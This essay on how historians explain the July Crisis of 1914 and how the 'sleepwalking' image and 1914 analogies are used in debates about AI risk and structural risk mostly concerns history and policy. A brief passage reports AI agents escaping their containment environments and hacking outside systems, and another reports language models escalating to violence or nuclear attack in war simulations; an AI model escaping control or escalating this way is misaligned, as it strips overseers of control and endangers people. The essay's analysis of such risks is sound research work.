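McMeekin imagines that without the murders at Sarajevo, France would have stayed absorbed in July 1914 by the trial of a former finance minister's wife for shooting a newspaper editor, and Ireland would have preoccupied Britain for years. This is a good reason to think that neither country would have sought a war. But Levy's argument is about Germany, whose leaders might have seen a Britain on the edge of civil war as an even better opportunity.

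Historians have reached no consensus on this claim, and it is hard to see how they could, since the evidence would have to come from crises that never took place. Their agreement about 1914 concerns a different question, so it does not show that most of them reject this claim.

### Could leaders still stop after mobilization?

Few specialists still defend the popular version of "war by timetable", but many, including some who insist the leaders had choices, accept a narrower one. Krumeich, who gives Germany the main responsibility, says the Schlieffen Plan's strict timetable left German politicians very little room to negotiate. Mombauer agrees that Germany could not have let Russia keep its head start.

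MacMillan goes further than the evidence allows when she writes that a general war was avoidable "up to the last moment on 4 August". By then Germany was already at war with Russia and France. The British cabinet could still decide whether Britain would join, but it could not have prevented a war among the continental powers.

Historians also disagree about whether Russia could have stopped short of general mobilization. McMeekin calls its partial mobilization a "fiction", because he thinks the army had no workable plan for one and the government announced it to reassure France and Britain. Krumeich accepts Stevenson's view that the partial mobilization was armed diplomacy, much like Russia's conduct during the Balkan Wars, when the government took military precautions and kept negotiating. Keith Neilson, a historian of British relations with Russia, objected to McMeekin that "to prepare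 to defend oneself is not the same as throwing the first punch". If McMeekin is right, Russia had less chance of avoiding general mobilization than its announcements implied, but Germany still had to decide how to respond.

### Did structure make war more likely?

Mombauer writes that historians no longer see underlying factors such as the alliance system as causes of the war. Jones had described the same trend more cautiously two years earlier. In her account, recent historians emphasize July 1914 and treat the longer-term causes as secondary and contributory.

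Jones's description fits the books better. Stevenson still gives the arms race an important part, and Clark gives one to the alliance between France and Russia. Otte thinks Russia's rapid recovery after 1912 changed every power's calculations. Even Krumeich, who says that Germany and Austria-Hungary lit the powder keg, adds that others had helped fill it.

Gordon Martel seems to be the clearest opponent of structural explanations. He writes that real people were responsible for the war, and not "unseen, barely understood forces beyond their control". That excludes forces that took the decision away from the leaders, but not pressures that they saw clearly and responded to badly. The growth of the Russian army, for example, frightened Moltke because he understood it very well.

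Most historians of the crisis would probably accept that structural conditions made war more likely, though few put it in those terms. They disagree about which conditions mattered and how much. Few historians still defend the domestic motive that Fischer proposed for Germany, and Krumeich says nobody has been able to prove one for Poincaré or the Tsar either.

### Why political scientists keep structural explanations

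In their 2014 volume, which brought together historians and political scientists, Levy and Vasquez note that historians usually write about the "origins" of the war and political scientists about its "causes". A historian can be satisfied with an account of how this war came about, but political scientists want an explanation that they can also apply to other wars. Shifts in power and rigid alliances are more promising for that purpose than a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo, because they recur.

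Structural change is also central to realism, the school of political science that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Realists who study 1914 therefore tend to start with Russia's growth and Germany's fear of it. In the 1970s Robert North and his colleagues ran a "1914 project" that examined both the changing international structure and the leaders' misperceptions. Diplomatic historians were often very critical of it, especially of its attempts at quantification.

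The popularity of structural explanations among political scientists is weak evidence that they are right about this war. Levy and Vasquez note that 1914 has had an outsized influence on theories of conflict, which scholars then test against the same war. A theory built to fit 1914 will naturally fit it. The historian Paul Kennedy complained in 1984 that the war offers so much data that "conclusions can be drawn from it to suit any a priori hypothesis".

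His complaint applies to historians too, because those who look for a careless minister can find one in every capital. The dispute also doesn't split neatly between the two professions, since Schroeder was a historian and Lebow is a political scientist.

### Will the agreement last?

Scholars have changed their minds about 1914 many times. In 1929 Bernadotte Schmitt reviewed four books on the war's origins and found it "somewhat melancholy" that four fair-minded men had used the same materials and failed to agree. He hoped that discussion across borders might one day bring something close to "an identity of opinion". May and Williamson borrowed his phrase for the title of *An Identity of Opinion* (2007), in which they concluded that historians were still far from clear about what the leaders of 1914 thought was happening or how they weighed their options.

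Jervis quotes Schmitt's remark at the start of the 2017 forum and is confident that it will always be true. He says there may be periods of consensus, but "they will not last". He attributes this partly to scholars' curiosity and partly to their careers, both of which reward saying something new. Mulligan similarly calls each past consensus fragile and short-lived.

The recent history of the argument over responsibility bears them out:

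- In 2007 Röhl could still claim "something close to consensus" that the policies of Berlin and Vienna had brought about the war.
- In 2013 Jones found it very difficult to dismiss the case for joint German and Austro-Hungarian responsibility. She called McMeekin's emphasis on Russia and Schmidt's on France a minority view.
- A year later, Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, wrote that the "German paradigm" was eroding. He cited research that showed a more culpable Serbia and a more aggressive alliance between France and Russia, though he kept Germany at the centre of the story.
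- Also in 2014, the historian R. J. W. Evans reviewed six new books and judged Fischer's thesis "almost dead".

Williamson found new merit in an article that the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart published in the *New York Times* on 2 August 1914, which blamed the war on Austrian fear of a Serb empire. Volker Berghahn was not persuaded, and wrote in the *Cambridge History of the First World War* that Berlin and Vienna were still the best places to look for the war's causes. Fata's survey of English-language work since the centenary, *Towards a New Consensus?* (2022), describes "a flourishing of theses and arguments" rather than a return to the older agreement.

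Opinion about inevitability could shift as well. Mulligan traces part of the present view to the end of the Cold War, which showed that a long confrontation between great powers need not end in a general war. Historians then began to ask how Europe had stayed at peace for four decades before 1914. In a more dangerous period, they might again focus on what had made that peace fragile.

Historians now emphasize individual decisions, partly, as Otte says, in reaction to an earlier generation that wrote almost entirely about structural forces. Younger historians may react against this emphasis in turn. The case against an inevitable war in 1914 should survive such a change, because it depends mainly on facts about the crisis, such as how close the assassination came to failing.

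### Avoidable and dangerously likely

Much of this disagreement looks sharper than it is because people treat structure and choice as competing explanations. Levy and Vasquez describe how the two work together. Structure sets incentives and limits, and domestic politics affects what each government wants and can do. A few leaders then decide, guided by their beliefs about what the others will do, and over time the interaction between states changes the structure itself.

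According to Mombauer, military planners in both France and Germany thought they could win quickly only by going through Belgium. Geography and military technology made the plan attractive in both countries, but the French generals had to drop it because of the diplomatic damage it would do, while Germany's political leaders raised no objection. Mombauer attributes the difference to Germany's political culture, which gave civilians little control over the army. That culture also constrained Bethmann, though a bolder chancellor might have challenged it.

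Ideas of honour are just as hard to classify. Jones cites the historian Ute Frevert, who argues that masculine ideas of honour kept states from backing down in July 1914. Like the beliefs Schroeder described, this code was beyond any one minister's power to change, though a minister could have defied it if he accepted serious consequences.

The best recent narratives combine both kinds of explanation. Mulligan points out that Clark and Otte describe many individual decisions in their books but tend to see the crisis in terms of the whole system. Mombauer also uses both. She reports that historians now stress the choices of key individuals, but near the end of her essay she writes that Britain "had no real choice" about entering the war, and that almost all the governments had reached a similar dead end.

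Some invented figures show how a war can be both avoidable and dangerously likely. Suppose that a crisis like that of July 1914 would have carried a 5 per cent chance of general war ten years earlier, and that the arms race, the Balkan Wars and the decline of the Concert of Europe had raised the chance to 40 per cent. Peace would still have been more likely than war, and a better decision in Berlin or Vienna could have secured it. But in a hundred such crises, about forty would have ended in war instead of five, and the change in conditions would have caused roughly thirty-five of those forty wars.

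A historian of July 1914 could study one of those forty wars and correctly find that it depended on the blank cheque, while a historian of the previous decade could correctly explain why there were forty wars rather than five. They would contradict each other only if the historian of the decade claimed that no decision open to the leaders could have kept the peace, or the historian of July 1914 claimed that the conditions had made no difference to the risk.

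## "Sleepwalking" as a warning, from 1914 to AI

Politicians have taken much more from the title of Clark's book than from this research. Many now warn of "sleepwalking" into war, and people also use the word, or images like it, about AI. Some are comparing the present with 1914, while others are only using an idiom older than the book.

A speaker who says that people are sleepwalking may be making any of three claims about them:

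- They do not know the danger is there.
- They know about it but let things drift.
- Each of them acts sensibly, and their actions add up to a disaster.

Clark mostly meant the last, as he explained in an interview with Kemp and Meduna (2014), in *Are We Sleepwalking Towards War?*.

### German politicians and Ukraine

Angela Merkel urged her ministers to read *The Sleepwalkers*. In 2014 the former chancellor Helmut Schmidt compared the crisis over Ukraine with 1914 in an article called "Us sleepwalkers". After Russia's full invasion in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz cited the book as a study of how irresponsible politicians could goad one another into a war that was in nobody's interest. According to The Guardian, he reportedly told journalists he would be "no Kaiser Wilhelm".

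The New Statesman (2022) wrote that parts of the German elite feared "stumbling inadvertently into conflict". It said Clark showed how the alliance system "dragged" Europe into a regional war. But Clark had argued that governments made choices about their alliances, such as France's promise to Russia in 1912.

The British journalist Nick Cohen accused German politicians of using the book to justify appeasing Vladimir Putin. Attree (2022) defended the comparison with 1914 as a warning against people who "glibly downplay" the risk of escalation. The risk was real, but 1914 does not show that caution is always the best way to reduce it. If Levy is right that an early British warning would have made Germany restrain Austria-Hungary, a government that wants to avoid a similar war may need to say early and plainly what it will do.

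Clark himself had encouraged the cautious reading. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, he recommended "the rhetoric of restraint" and said that Western leaders were right to be conciliatory. He also called Putin the only sleepwalker in the crisis. This hardly fits his own definition of sleepwalking, which requires several governments whose decisions combine badly.

In 2022 Clark told The Guardian that there was "no analogy" between 1914 and the war in Ukraine, because this time one power had plainly broken the peace. He complained that sleepwalking had become "a cipher" for avoiding any risk. In DW's *From WWI to Russia's war* (2022), he said that the Russian build-up had reminded him of 1914 while he still thought Putin might withdraw the troops after winning concessions. But he has never rejected all comparisons. He had written in the London Review of Books that a world of declining empires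 and rising powers "invites comparison with the Europe of 1914".

In February 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he feared that the world was not sleepwalking into a wider war but going there "with its eyes wide open", according to the United Nations text of his speech. Axios reported the opposite in its headline, *UN chief fears world is "sleepwalking" into a wider war* (2023).

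### Kissinger's comparisons

In the years before his death in 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, compared the present with 1914 several times and usually brought up AI. One occasion was the publication of a book on AI he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to the Financial Times article *US and China must heed Kissinger’s stark warnings*, he likened the United States and China to prewar Britain and Germany, which he thought had been badly informed about each other. He said neither the United States nor China knew enough about AI to tell who was ahead.

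This is a claim about ignorance, and it is partly right about 1914. But better information about Britain would not have helped the Germans much while the British cabinet was undecided.

In *The Push for Peace*, a December 2022 essay for *The Spectator*, Kissinger credited Clark with the phrase and wrote that Europe's leaders had sleepwalked into a war none of them would have entered if they had foreseen the result. That is probably true of most of them, but it would also be true of leaders who knowingly took a risk and lost, so it does not show that they failed to see the risk. Kissinger used the comparison to argue for a negotiated peace in Ukraine, beginning with a ceasefire along the line from before the 2022 invasion.

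He then said that autonomous weapons could identify threats for themselves and might "start their own war". If machines could do that, humans would have far less control than they had in 1914, when the Tsar could still withdraw a mobilization order.

Kissinger gave his best-known version of the warning in the spring of 2023, when he told The Economist that the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War One situation" (*A conversation with Henry Kissinger*, 2023). He said that neither had much room for political concessions and that any disturbance could have catastrophic consequences. His warning differs from all three claims about sleepwalking, because leaders can be fully awake and still have very few options.

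Bove (2023), reporting the interview for Fortune, quotes him as saying that a military confrontation between two such powers had historically been "inevitable", but he added that nuclear weapons and AI made the circumstances abnormal. He proposed that each president appoint a few advisers with quick access to their counterparts, and that the two presidents meet once or twice a year. He would hardly have proposed this if he had thought war was bound to come.

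He seems to have found the nuclear age a more useful comparison for AI itself than 1914. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents that have helped keep the peace.

### Comparisons and idioms in talk about AI

In November 2026 James Lindsay, a foreign-policy scholar, asked the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad whether the world was back in 1914. Lindsay's summary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, warns that countries can move towards a war no one wants. It also quotes Westad as saying that some people in 1914 thought that if war was coming, it had better come now. Those people wanted war, or at least preferred it to waiting, so they are poor examples of leaders who never chose war.

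Westad's main lesson is that governments should end small conflicts before they spread. Lindsay mentions AI only briefly, as something that puts some decisions "beyond human reach". He compares 1914 with the danger of war between great powers, which AI might make harder to control, and not with the development of AI.

The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* compares the AI race between the United States and China to the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914, which it calls a self-fulfilling cycle of escalation. This is close to Clark's meaning, since each side arms because it expects the other to. Clark similarly said in 2014 that the powers had "helped to make the worst happen" by preparing for it.

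But the naval race is a weak example, because it was already slowing by 1914. The race between the continental armies would have been a better one.

Other writers use the image without referring to history. In *AI's Three Dark Paths*, a newsletter essay about the dangers that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has listed, Gomez writes that "we're sleepwalking straight into it", meaning that people are not paying attention. Fortune (2026) opened a July report on a British campaign for AI safety with the frog that does not know it is being boiled, and said that lawmakers in London felt the same about advanced AI. But lawmakers who felt that way were already aware of the danger, and the House of Lords had debated it at least twice by then.

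In the first of those debates, on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax said that the leading companies were racing to build superintelligent AI "despite the risks they acknowledge". Three weeks later, in another debate, Lord Hunt said that each company felt compelled to move faster because its competitors were doing so, and he called for an international moratorium. Both transcripts are on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website about the British parliament.

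Both peers thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help, and the campaign in Fortune's report is also ControlAI's. So people on the same side of the debate use images that seem to conflict, but they may be describing different people, since much of the public may not have noticed the danger while the heads of the companies have.

Similarly, in 1914 a handful of men chose to risk a war while the people Lloyd George remembered were bringing in their hay. In both cases "sleepwalking" describes the public much better than it describes the people in charge.

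### Developers who know the danger

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the risks of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his doubt that our institutions have the maturity to handle "almost unimaginable power". According to Lord Hunt, speaking in the House of Lords, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos the same month that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that by August more than a thousand people at the leading companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter asking for a deliberate slowdown.

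In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace". Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him within days, according to *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), an essay by the historian who studied the bond markets of 1914. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

The American government was not persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

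All of these people know the argument that AI is dangerous. Bessent's reasoning resembles Bethmann's in July 1914, since both men weighed an immediate danger against a rival's growing strength and decided that falling behind was worse. The closest image for that choice is a bet. Fortune used this image in a February headline, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026), and so did the departing employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

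"Calculated risk" may still be too generous a term, because the odds with AI are unknown, unlike those in Russian roulette. Garton Ash quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Bethmann's gamble on British neutrality was no better calculated. In both cases the people taking the risk also imposed it on millions who had no say.

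"Reckless" may be a better word than "sleepwalking". Lawyers use it for someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk. In the January debate Baroness Foster distinguished intentional harm from AI from "unintentional or reckless harm". Lloyd George had the same distinction in mind when he said he would convict the leaders of 1914 of manslaughter. The word is fair to AI developers only if they lack a good enough reason to continue. Some would say that their rivals would build the technology anyway and take less care.

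The word "sleepwalking" leaves out the question of why leaders acted as they did, because sleepwalkers don't act for reasons. Prospect's *First World War* criticises Clark's title on this ground, saying that it relieves Germany even of responsibility. Calling an event inevitable can also obscure people's responsibility for it. When Bethmann said that the stone had started rolling, he left out how much he had done to push it. Amodei has called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that is "inevitable". But he meant that facing the test was inevitable, not failing it, and by asking for a slower pace he conceded that people can choose how fast to go.

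In the debate of 8 January, Baroness Kidron described more exactly how responsibility disappears. She said that AI will escape control because people have designed systems in which "no one is responsible, no one can see clearly". On her account, Parliament can ask who designed them.

Public warnings are not perfect evidence of what the speakers believe, either. The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, says that Amodei and Altman want to form a cartel and are worried about being sued. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it used as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China. The governments of 1914 also chose their words considering who would be blamed. Even if Sacks is right about the motives, the companies cannot later say that nobody told them about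 the danger.

The choice of image also affects what people think should be done. If everyone is asleep, the remedy is to wake them, and Clark himself said in 2022 that Putin had "woken us all up". Warnings help much less when people already know the danger. Hassabis already knows that AI is dangerous, but he needs to know that the others will stop if he does. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term, largely because of the American government. Garton Ash doubts that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would make governments cooperate enough, since companies would still compete for profit and states for power.

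### The case for keeping the image

Even so, people can understand a danger in general and misjudge the next step towards it. The German leaders of July 1914 knew that a war with Serbia might spread, but thought that their particular promise to Austria-Hungary, at that moment, probably would not cause a wider war. Bethmann knew that mobilization meant war, but apparently did not know how little time the Liège plan would leave him.

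AI developers may be in a similar position. Lord Goldsmith reminded the Lords that Amodei had admitted people understand "maybe" 3 per cent of how AI systems work. A company can therefore take the possibility of losing control very seriously and still be wrong about what the model it is training will do. According to Garton Ash, within a few months in 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of the environments meant to contain them and hacked into outside systems.

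Ferguson thinks that evidence of this kind is the real reason Anthropic wants to slow down. He points out that people at the company had talked about human extinction for years and had even raised money that way. If he is right, they changed their minds because they saw what their own models had done. Until then they had been, in Clark's phrase, "watchful but unseeing" about something they discussed all the time.

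## Do structural arguments about AI risk depend on 1914?

Anyone who warns that people are sleepwalking assumes that they would act differently if they saw the danger. Some researchers doubt that seeing it would be enough. They think AI could change incentives so much that careful, well-meaning people would still take serious risks, even if nobody misused the technology and it never malfunctioned. They call this structural risk, and an early article about it uses the railways of 1914 as an example.

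Citing 1914 could be a problem for structural arguments about AI risk, because few specialists still accept the popular story of a "war by timetable". The seriousness of the problem depends on how much of the argument rests on that example.

### Trains that worked as intended

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the usual practice of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. They pointed out that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal making a fake video or a car misreading the road. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes people's situation. For example, it might make defensive preparations look like an attack, or make a competition seem to have only one winner.

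They use the railways as their example, describing "a prominent interpretation" in which interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On this view, the railways contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. They add that the importance of railroads "continues to be debated among historians and political scientists", but name no historian on either side. They keep the example because it shows how a technology could do great harm while working as intended.

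The caveat is fair, since "all-or-nothing" describes German mobilization well but Austro-Hungarian mobilization badly. The example only illustrates the kind of harm they mean. It could do that even if historians rejected it, although a false example would not show that such harm ever happens.

They also make the stronger assumption that changing what one agent does would often leave the danger about as great as before. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They do not derive this assumption from 1914 or any other case.

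The avalanche comparison works better for incidents than for decisions, because an avalanche involves no choices. Even if Thompson is right that another incident would have replaced the Sarajevo murders, Bethmann still had to decide what to promise Austria-Hungary.

Even for incidents, steepness is only part of the explanation. *Transitions between peace and systemic war* (2022) is something like a mathematical version of the avalanche. It treats the five great powers as a network of friendly and hostile ties, and calculates how close the network was to the threshold at which peace becomes unstable. In this model, some shocks are much more dangerous than others, and the most efficient trigger is a crisis that sets the members of the rival alliances against each other, as the quarrel over Serbia did.

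Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most detailed example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

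The case shows competition making people less careful, and the evidence for this is more direct than the evidence about railways. But the case is a problem for the claim about single agents, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on, or a chief executive who promised the unit more time, might well have prevented the death.

### What other writers on AI take from the war

Dafoe's later overview of the field, *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter written in 2022, never mentions 1914 and refers to railways only as one general-purpose technology among many. He argues from international anarchy, meaning the lack of any authority above states, and from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

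Dafoe also uses a bidding game to estimate how much risk two racing powers might accept. The players raise the level of risk until one gives up. In a standard version, each player bids on average a third of what the prize is worth. Suppose a leader thinks winning the AI race would be as great a gain as nuclear war would be a loss, and call that value *V*. A chance *p* of nuclear war is then an expected loss of *pV*, and setting *pV* equal to *V*/3 gives a risk of about 33 per cent. Dafoe adds that real leaders may do worse, because they may be overconfident or think their honour is at stake.

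Other writers use the war for different purposes. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, develops a general theory of structural risk, but his example from the First World War is unrestricted submarine warfare, not July 1914. Citing the defence analyst David Gompert, he says that all sides considered such warfare unthinkable until Germany began it. His theory would lose nothing without the example. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recalls that policymakers were unprepared for industrialization and that "the result was two global wars". Industrial technology explains why the wars were so destructive, but it explains much less about why they began.

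The most careful use of 1914 is about cyber weapons. In *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), Gavin, a historian, warns that other historians have challenged the idea that mobilization schedules drove an inadvertent war. He also complains that many international relations scholars still base their analogies on Fischer's work. He makes the comparison anyway, because policymakers will reason from history whatever historians say, and they might as well do it better.

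In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could provoke a war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether. They do not mention 1914, but they cite Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* as one of two sources for their claim that states have started preventive wars out of fear of a rival. Copeland thinks Germany chose war in 1914. If that war supports their argument at all, it does so as an example of a war that one government wanted, which is nearly the opposite of the railway story.

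At least one paper treats 1914 as evidence of inevitability, though it uses AI to study the war rather than drawing lessons about AI from it. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) has language models play the governments of 1914 and respond to various incidents. It argues that because minor incidents are bound to happen, a conflict like the First World War "was bound to occur eventually". Its results do not support this, because in one run every country mobilized and no war followed. Small risks add up to near certainty only if they last long enough, and Lebow and Levy disagree about whether the risks of 1914 would have.

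### Harm without misuse or malfunction

The structural argument about AI risk has several premises, and the history of 1914 bears on each differently. One premise is that a technology can make disaster more likely even if nobody misuses it and it doesn't malfunction.

The timetable story is a weaker example of this than it looks, because although the trains ran properly, the German army used them to invade a neutral country, which most people would call misuse. Russia's planned railways are a better example. Gavin describes how they turned Germany's lead in mobilization into a "wasting asset". The lines were unfinished, so they could not malfunction and no army could misuse them, but the prospect of them helped convince German generals not to wait.

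This version survives the criticism of the timetables, because Trachtenberg, Lebow and Schroeder all accept that Germany feared Russia's growth. Clark is more reluctant to explain the war by distant causes, but the premise is only that the railways raised the risk.

With AI, the equivalent fear is that a rival will soon gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this fear could lead to a preventive war between the United States and China. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons, which no power had in 1914. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

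The premise does not depend on 1914. Kilian's example of fossil fuels is enough to support it, since coal-fired engines worked as their owners wanted while steadily adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Nuclear deterrence is a closer parallel to the war. Some analysts worry that AI could find the submarines and mobile missiles that a country relies on to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of losing these weapons might make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

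Some of the other evidence supports a slightly different claim, that the way AI companies are organized is a reason to worry whatever the technology does to the world outside them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind three technological disasters. It argues that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice.

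### Speed and the time to decide

In his chapter, Dafoe warns of a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can manage. He takes the phrase from Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, who adapted it from the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices fell by more than a thousand points in minutes, partly because trading algorithms misread signals. Regulators have since installed circuit breakers that stop trading in a share if its price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar.

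*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how AI might speed up war, so that officers who want to keep up have to hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up war further. If several countries adopt automatic retaliation, a false alarm could become a full-scale war before anyone intervenes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which drone fleets have "red lines" written into their software. When one side crosses a line, the other side's automatic response crosses a deeper one, and this repeats until most of humanity is dead. The scenario is very like the old story of interlocking mobilization plans in 1914, except that the escalation happens without human decisions.

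In 1914, the Tsar cancelled general mobilization on 29 July, and Bethmann made his generals wait. On Trachtenberg's evidence, they knew how little time they had and still made choices. The July Crisis therefore supports the claim that technology can shorten the time for decisions, but it is not an example of technology taking decisions away from leaders. It is more useful as a contrast with automated retaliation, which would remove leaders' chance to delay or reverse a decision.

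*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this contrast in general terms. It argues that new tools of war used to change only what people could do, whereas AI also affects what they decide to do. This slightly overstates the difference, since Moltke's plan had already settled much of what Germany would do. But officers had written the plan, and the Kaiser could at least try to overrule it.

The crisis also gives reason not to assume that acting slowly is safe. If Otte and Levy are right, a faster Austrian strike or an earlier British warning might have prevented war among the great powers. Germany made its worst decision, the blank cheque to Austria, without any pressure from railway schedules.

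Decisions about using cyber weapons can be slow too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may do little to speed them up, because people will want or need to stay involved. The danger is greatest when fast operations leave too little time for a slow decision. This happened on 31 July 1914, when Germany had to respond to Russia's general mobilization while the negotiations over Serbia still needed days.

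Researchers have looked for evidence outside 1914. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, draw on the Cold War. Others have put AI in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which all five language models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones, but most occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

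*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put more recent models through simulated nuclear crises and found systematic differences between them. It predicts that militaries will increasingly use AI to select targets and judge the risk of escalation, though perhaps not to launch nuclear weapons. Simulations are weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. But if models differ this much, a government's choice of model matters, which does not fit easily with the idea that changing one actor would leave the risk about the same.

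### Would one different actor change anything?

1914 is a bad example for this premise. Lebow thinks there would have been no war that summer if the archduke had lived. Trachtenberg thinks the Tsar could have refused to mobilize, and Clark's book describes many people whose decisions mattered. Schroeder comes closest to supporting the premise, since he thinks no single minister could have restored the old rules. Levy and Thompson support it over a longer period, because they think a general war would probably have come anyway.

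The war required several governments to take risks, so a single government could have prevented it in July 1914. Many people could imagine that, with AI, one careless developer would be enough for things to go wrong.

| | Three governments, all of which must take a risk for war to start | Five companies, any of which can cause a disaster alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each | 74% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 0.74³ = 41% | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% |
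| Overall risk if one of them becomes perfectly safe | 0% | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% |

July 1914 was more like the case of the three governments, but Rendall and colleagues think AI could be more like that of the five companies. They borrow the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome, and they cite a survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on human-level AI in 2020. If they are right, the claim that one actor makes little difference may be truer of AI than of the war.

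The figures assume that nobody responds to what the others do. Dafoe notes in his chapter that if one side makes it easier for its leaders to leave a race, the other side may become more ambitious. He says the overall risk usually still falls, but by less than if the other side had not responded. That is a more hopeful view of unilateral restraint than the one he and Zwetsloot took in 2019.

One actor can also make the others safer. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think a country that learned how to control advanced AI would have the same reason to share its methods, since no country benefits if its rivals lose control of their AI.

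They also doubt that there is yet a race between two equally eager powers. In public, at least, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States have constructed and promoted the story of a race almost entirely by themselves. If he is right, a change in American policy could make a great deal of difference. Copeland argues similarly that the French and Russians thought war was inevitable in 1914 largely because Germany was making it so. Both arguments are hard to check because governments do not announce everything they intend.

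### Is coordination necessary?

Schroeder provides the best historical support for the premise that governments have to act together. He argues that no government could safely give up an advantage for the sake of peace unless the others did too, and his argument does not rely on railways. Clark's account of how the governments reacted to one another also fits the premise.

War in July could also have been avoided without coordination. Germany could have withheld its promise to support Austria-Hungary, and on Lebow's account there would have been no war if the archduke's driver had taken the right road. Cooperation mattered more over the longer run, because it might have kept Austria-Hungary from becoming so desperate.

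Trachtenberg's work suggests that governments in 1914 began to bargain seriously only when war was close. If the same is true of AI, governments may not agree on limits until something has frightened them badly. To avoid this, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for work on norms and institutions to start in a period of relative calm, so that governments would not have to argue about procedure once the danger was close.

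They say such an agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and some way to punish those who cross them. Monitoring may be the hardest part. Dafoe expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons have been, partly because the same systems have many valuable civilian uses. A country gains little from its three-hundredth warhead, but it may keep gaining from better AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

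Zwetsloot and Dafoe's evidence that countries can cooperate comes from later treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences until the United States left it in 2002. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is still in force, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These treaties show that rivals can manage a dangerous technology together, sometimes for decades. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country loses much less by giving up a refrigerant than by giving up a military advantage.

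### Does the example teach fatalism?

Someone could accept all four premises and still want writers on AI to stop using 1914. The timetable story suggests that nobody could have done much, and leaders who believe this about their own situation may act on that belief. Moltke wanted war sooner partly because he thought it was coming anyway. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in talk of an inevitable AI race, since China may feel compelled to join one if Americans keep insisting that it has begun.

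The example can also hide the people responsible. Competition put pressure on Uber's engineers, but someone switched off the brake, and someone made the engineers fear for their unit. Unlike a snow slope, which nobody builds, much of the pressure on AI companies is created by investors, executives and governments, so it would often be better to ask who created it.

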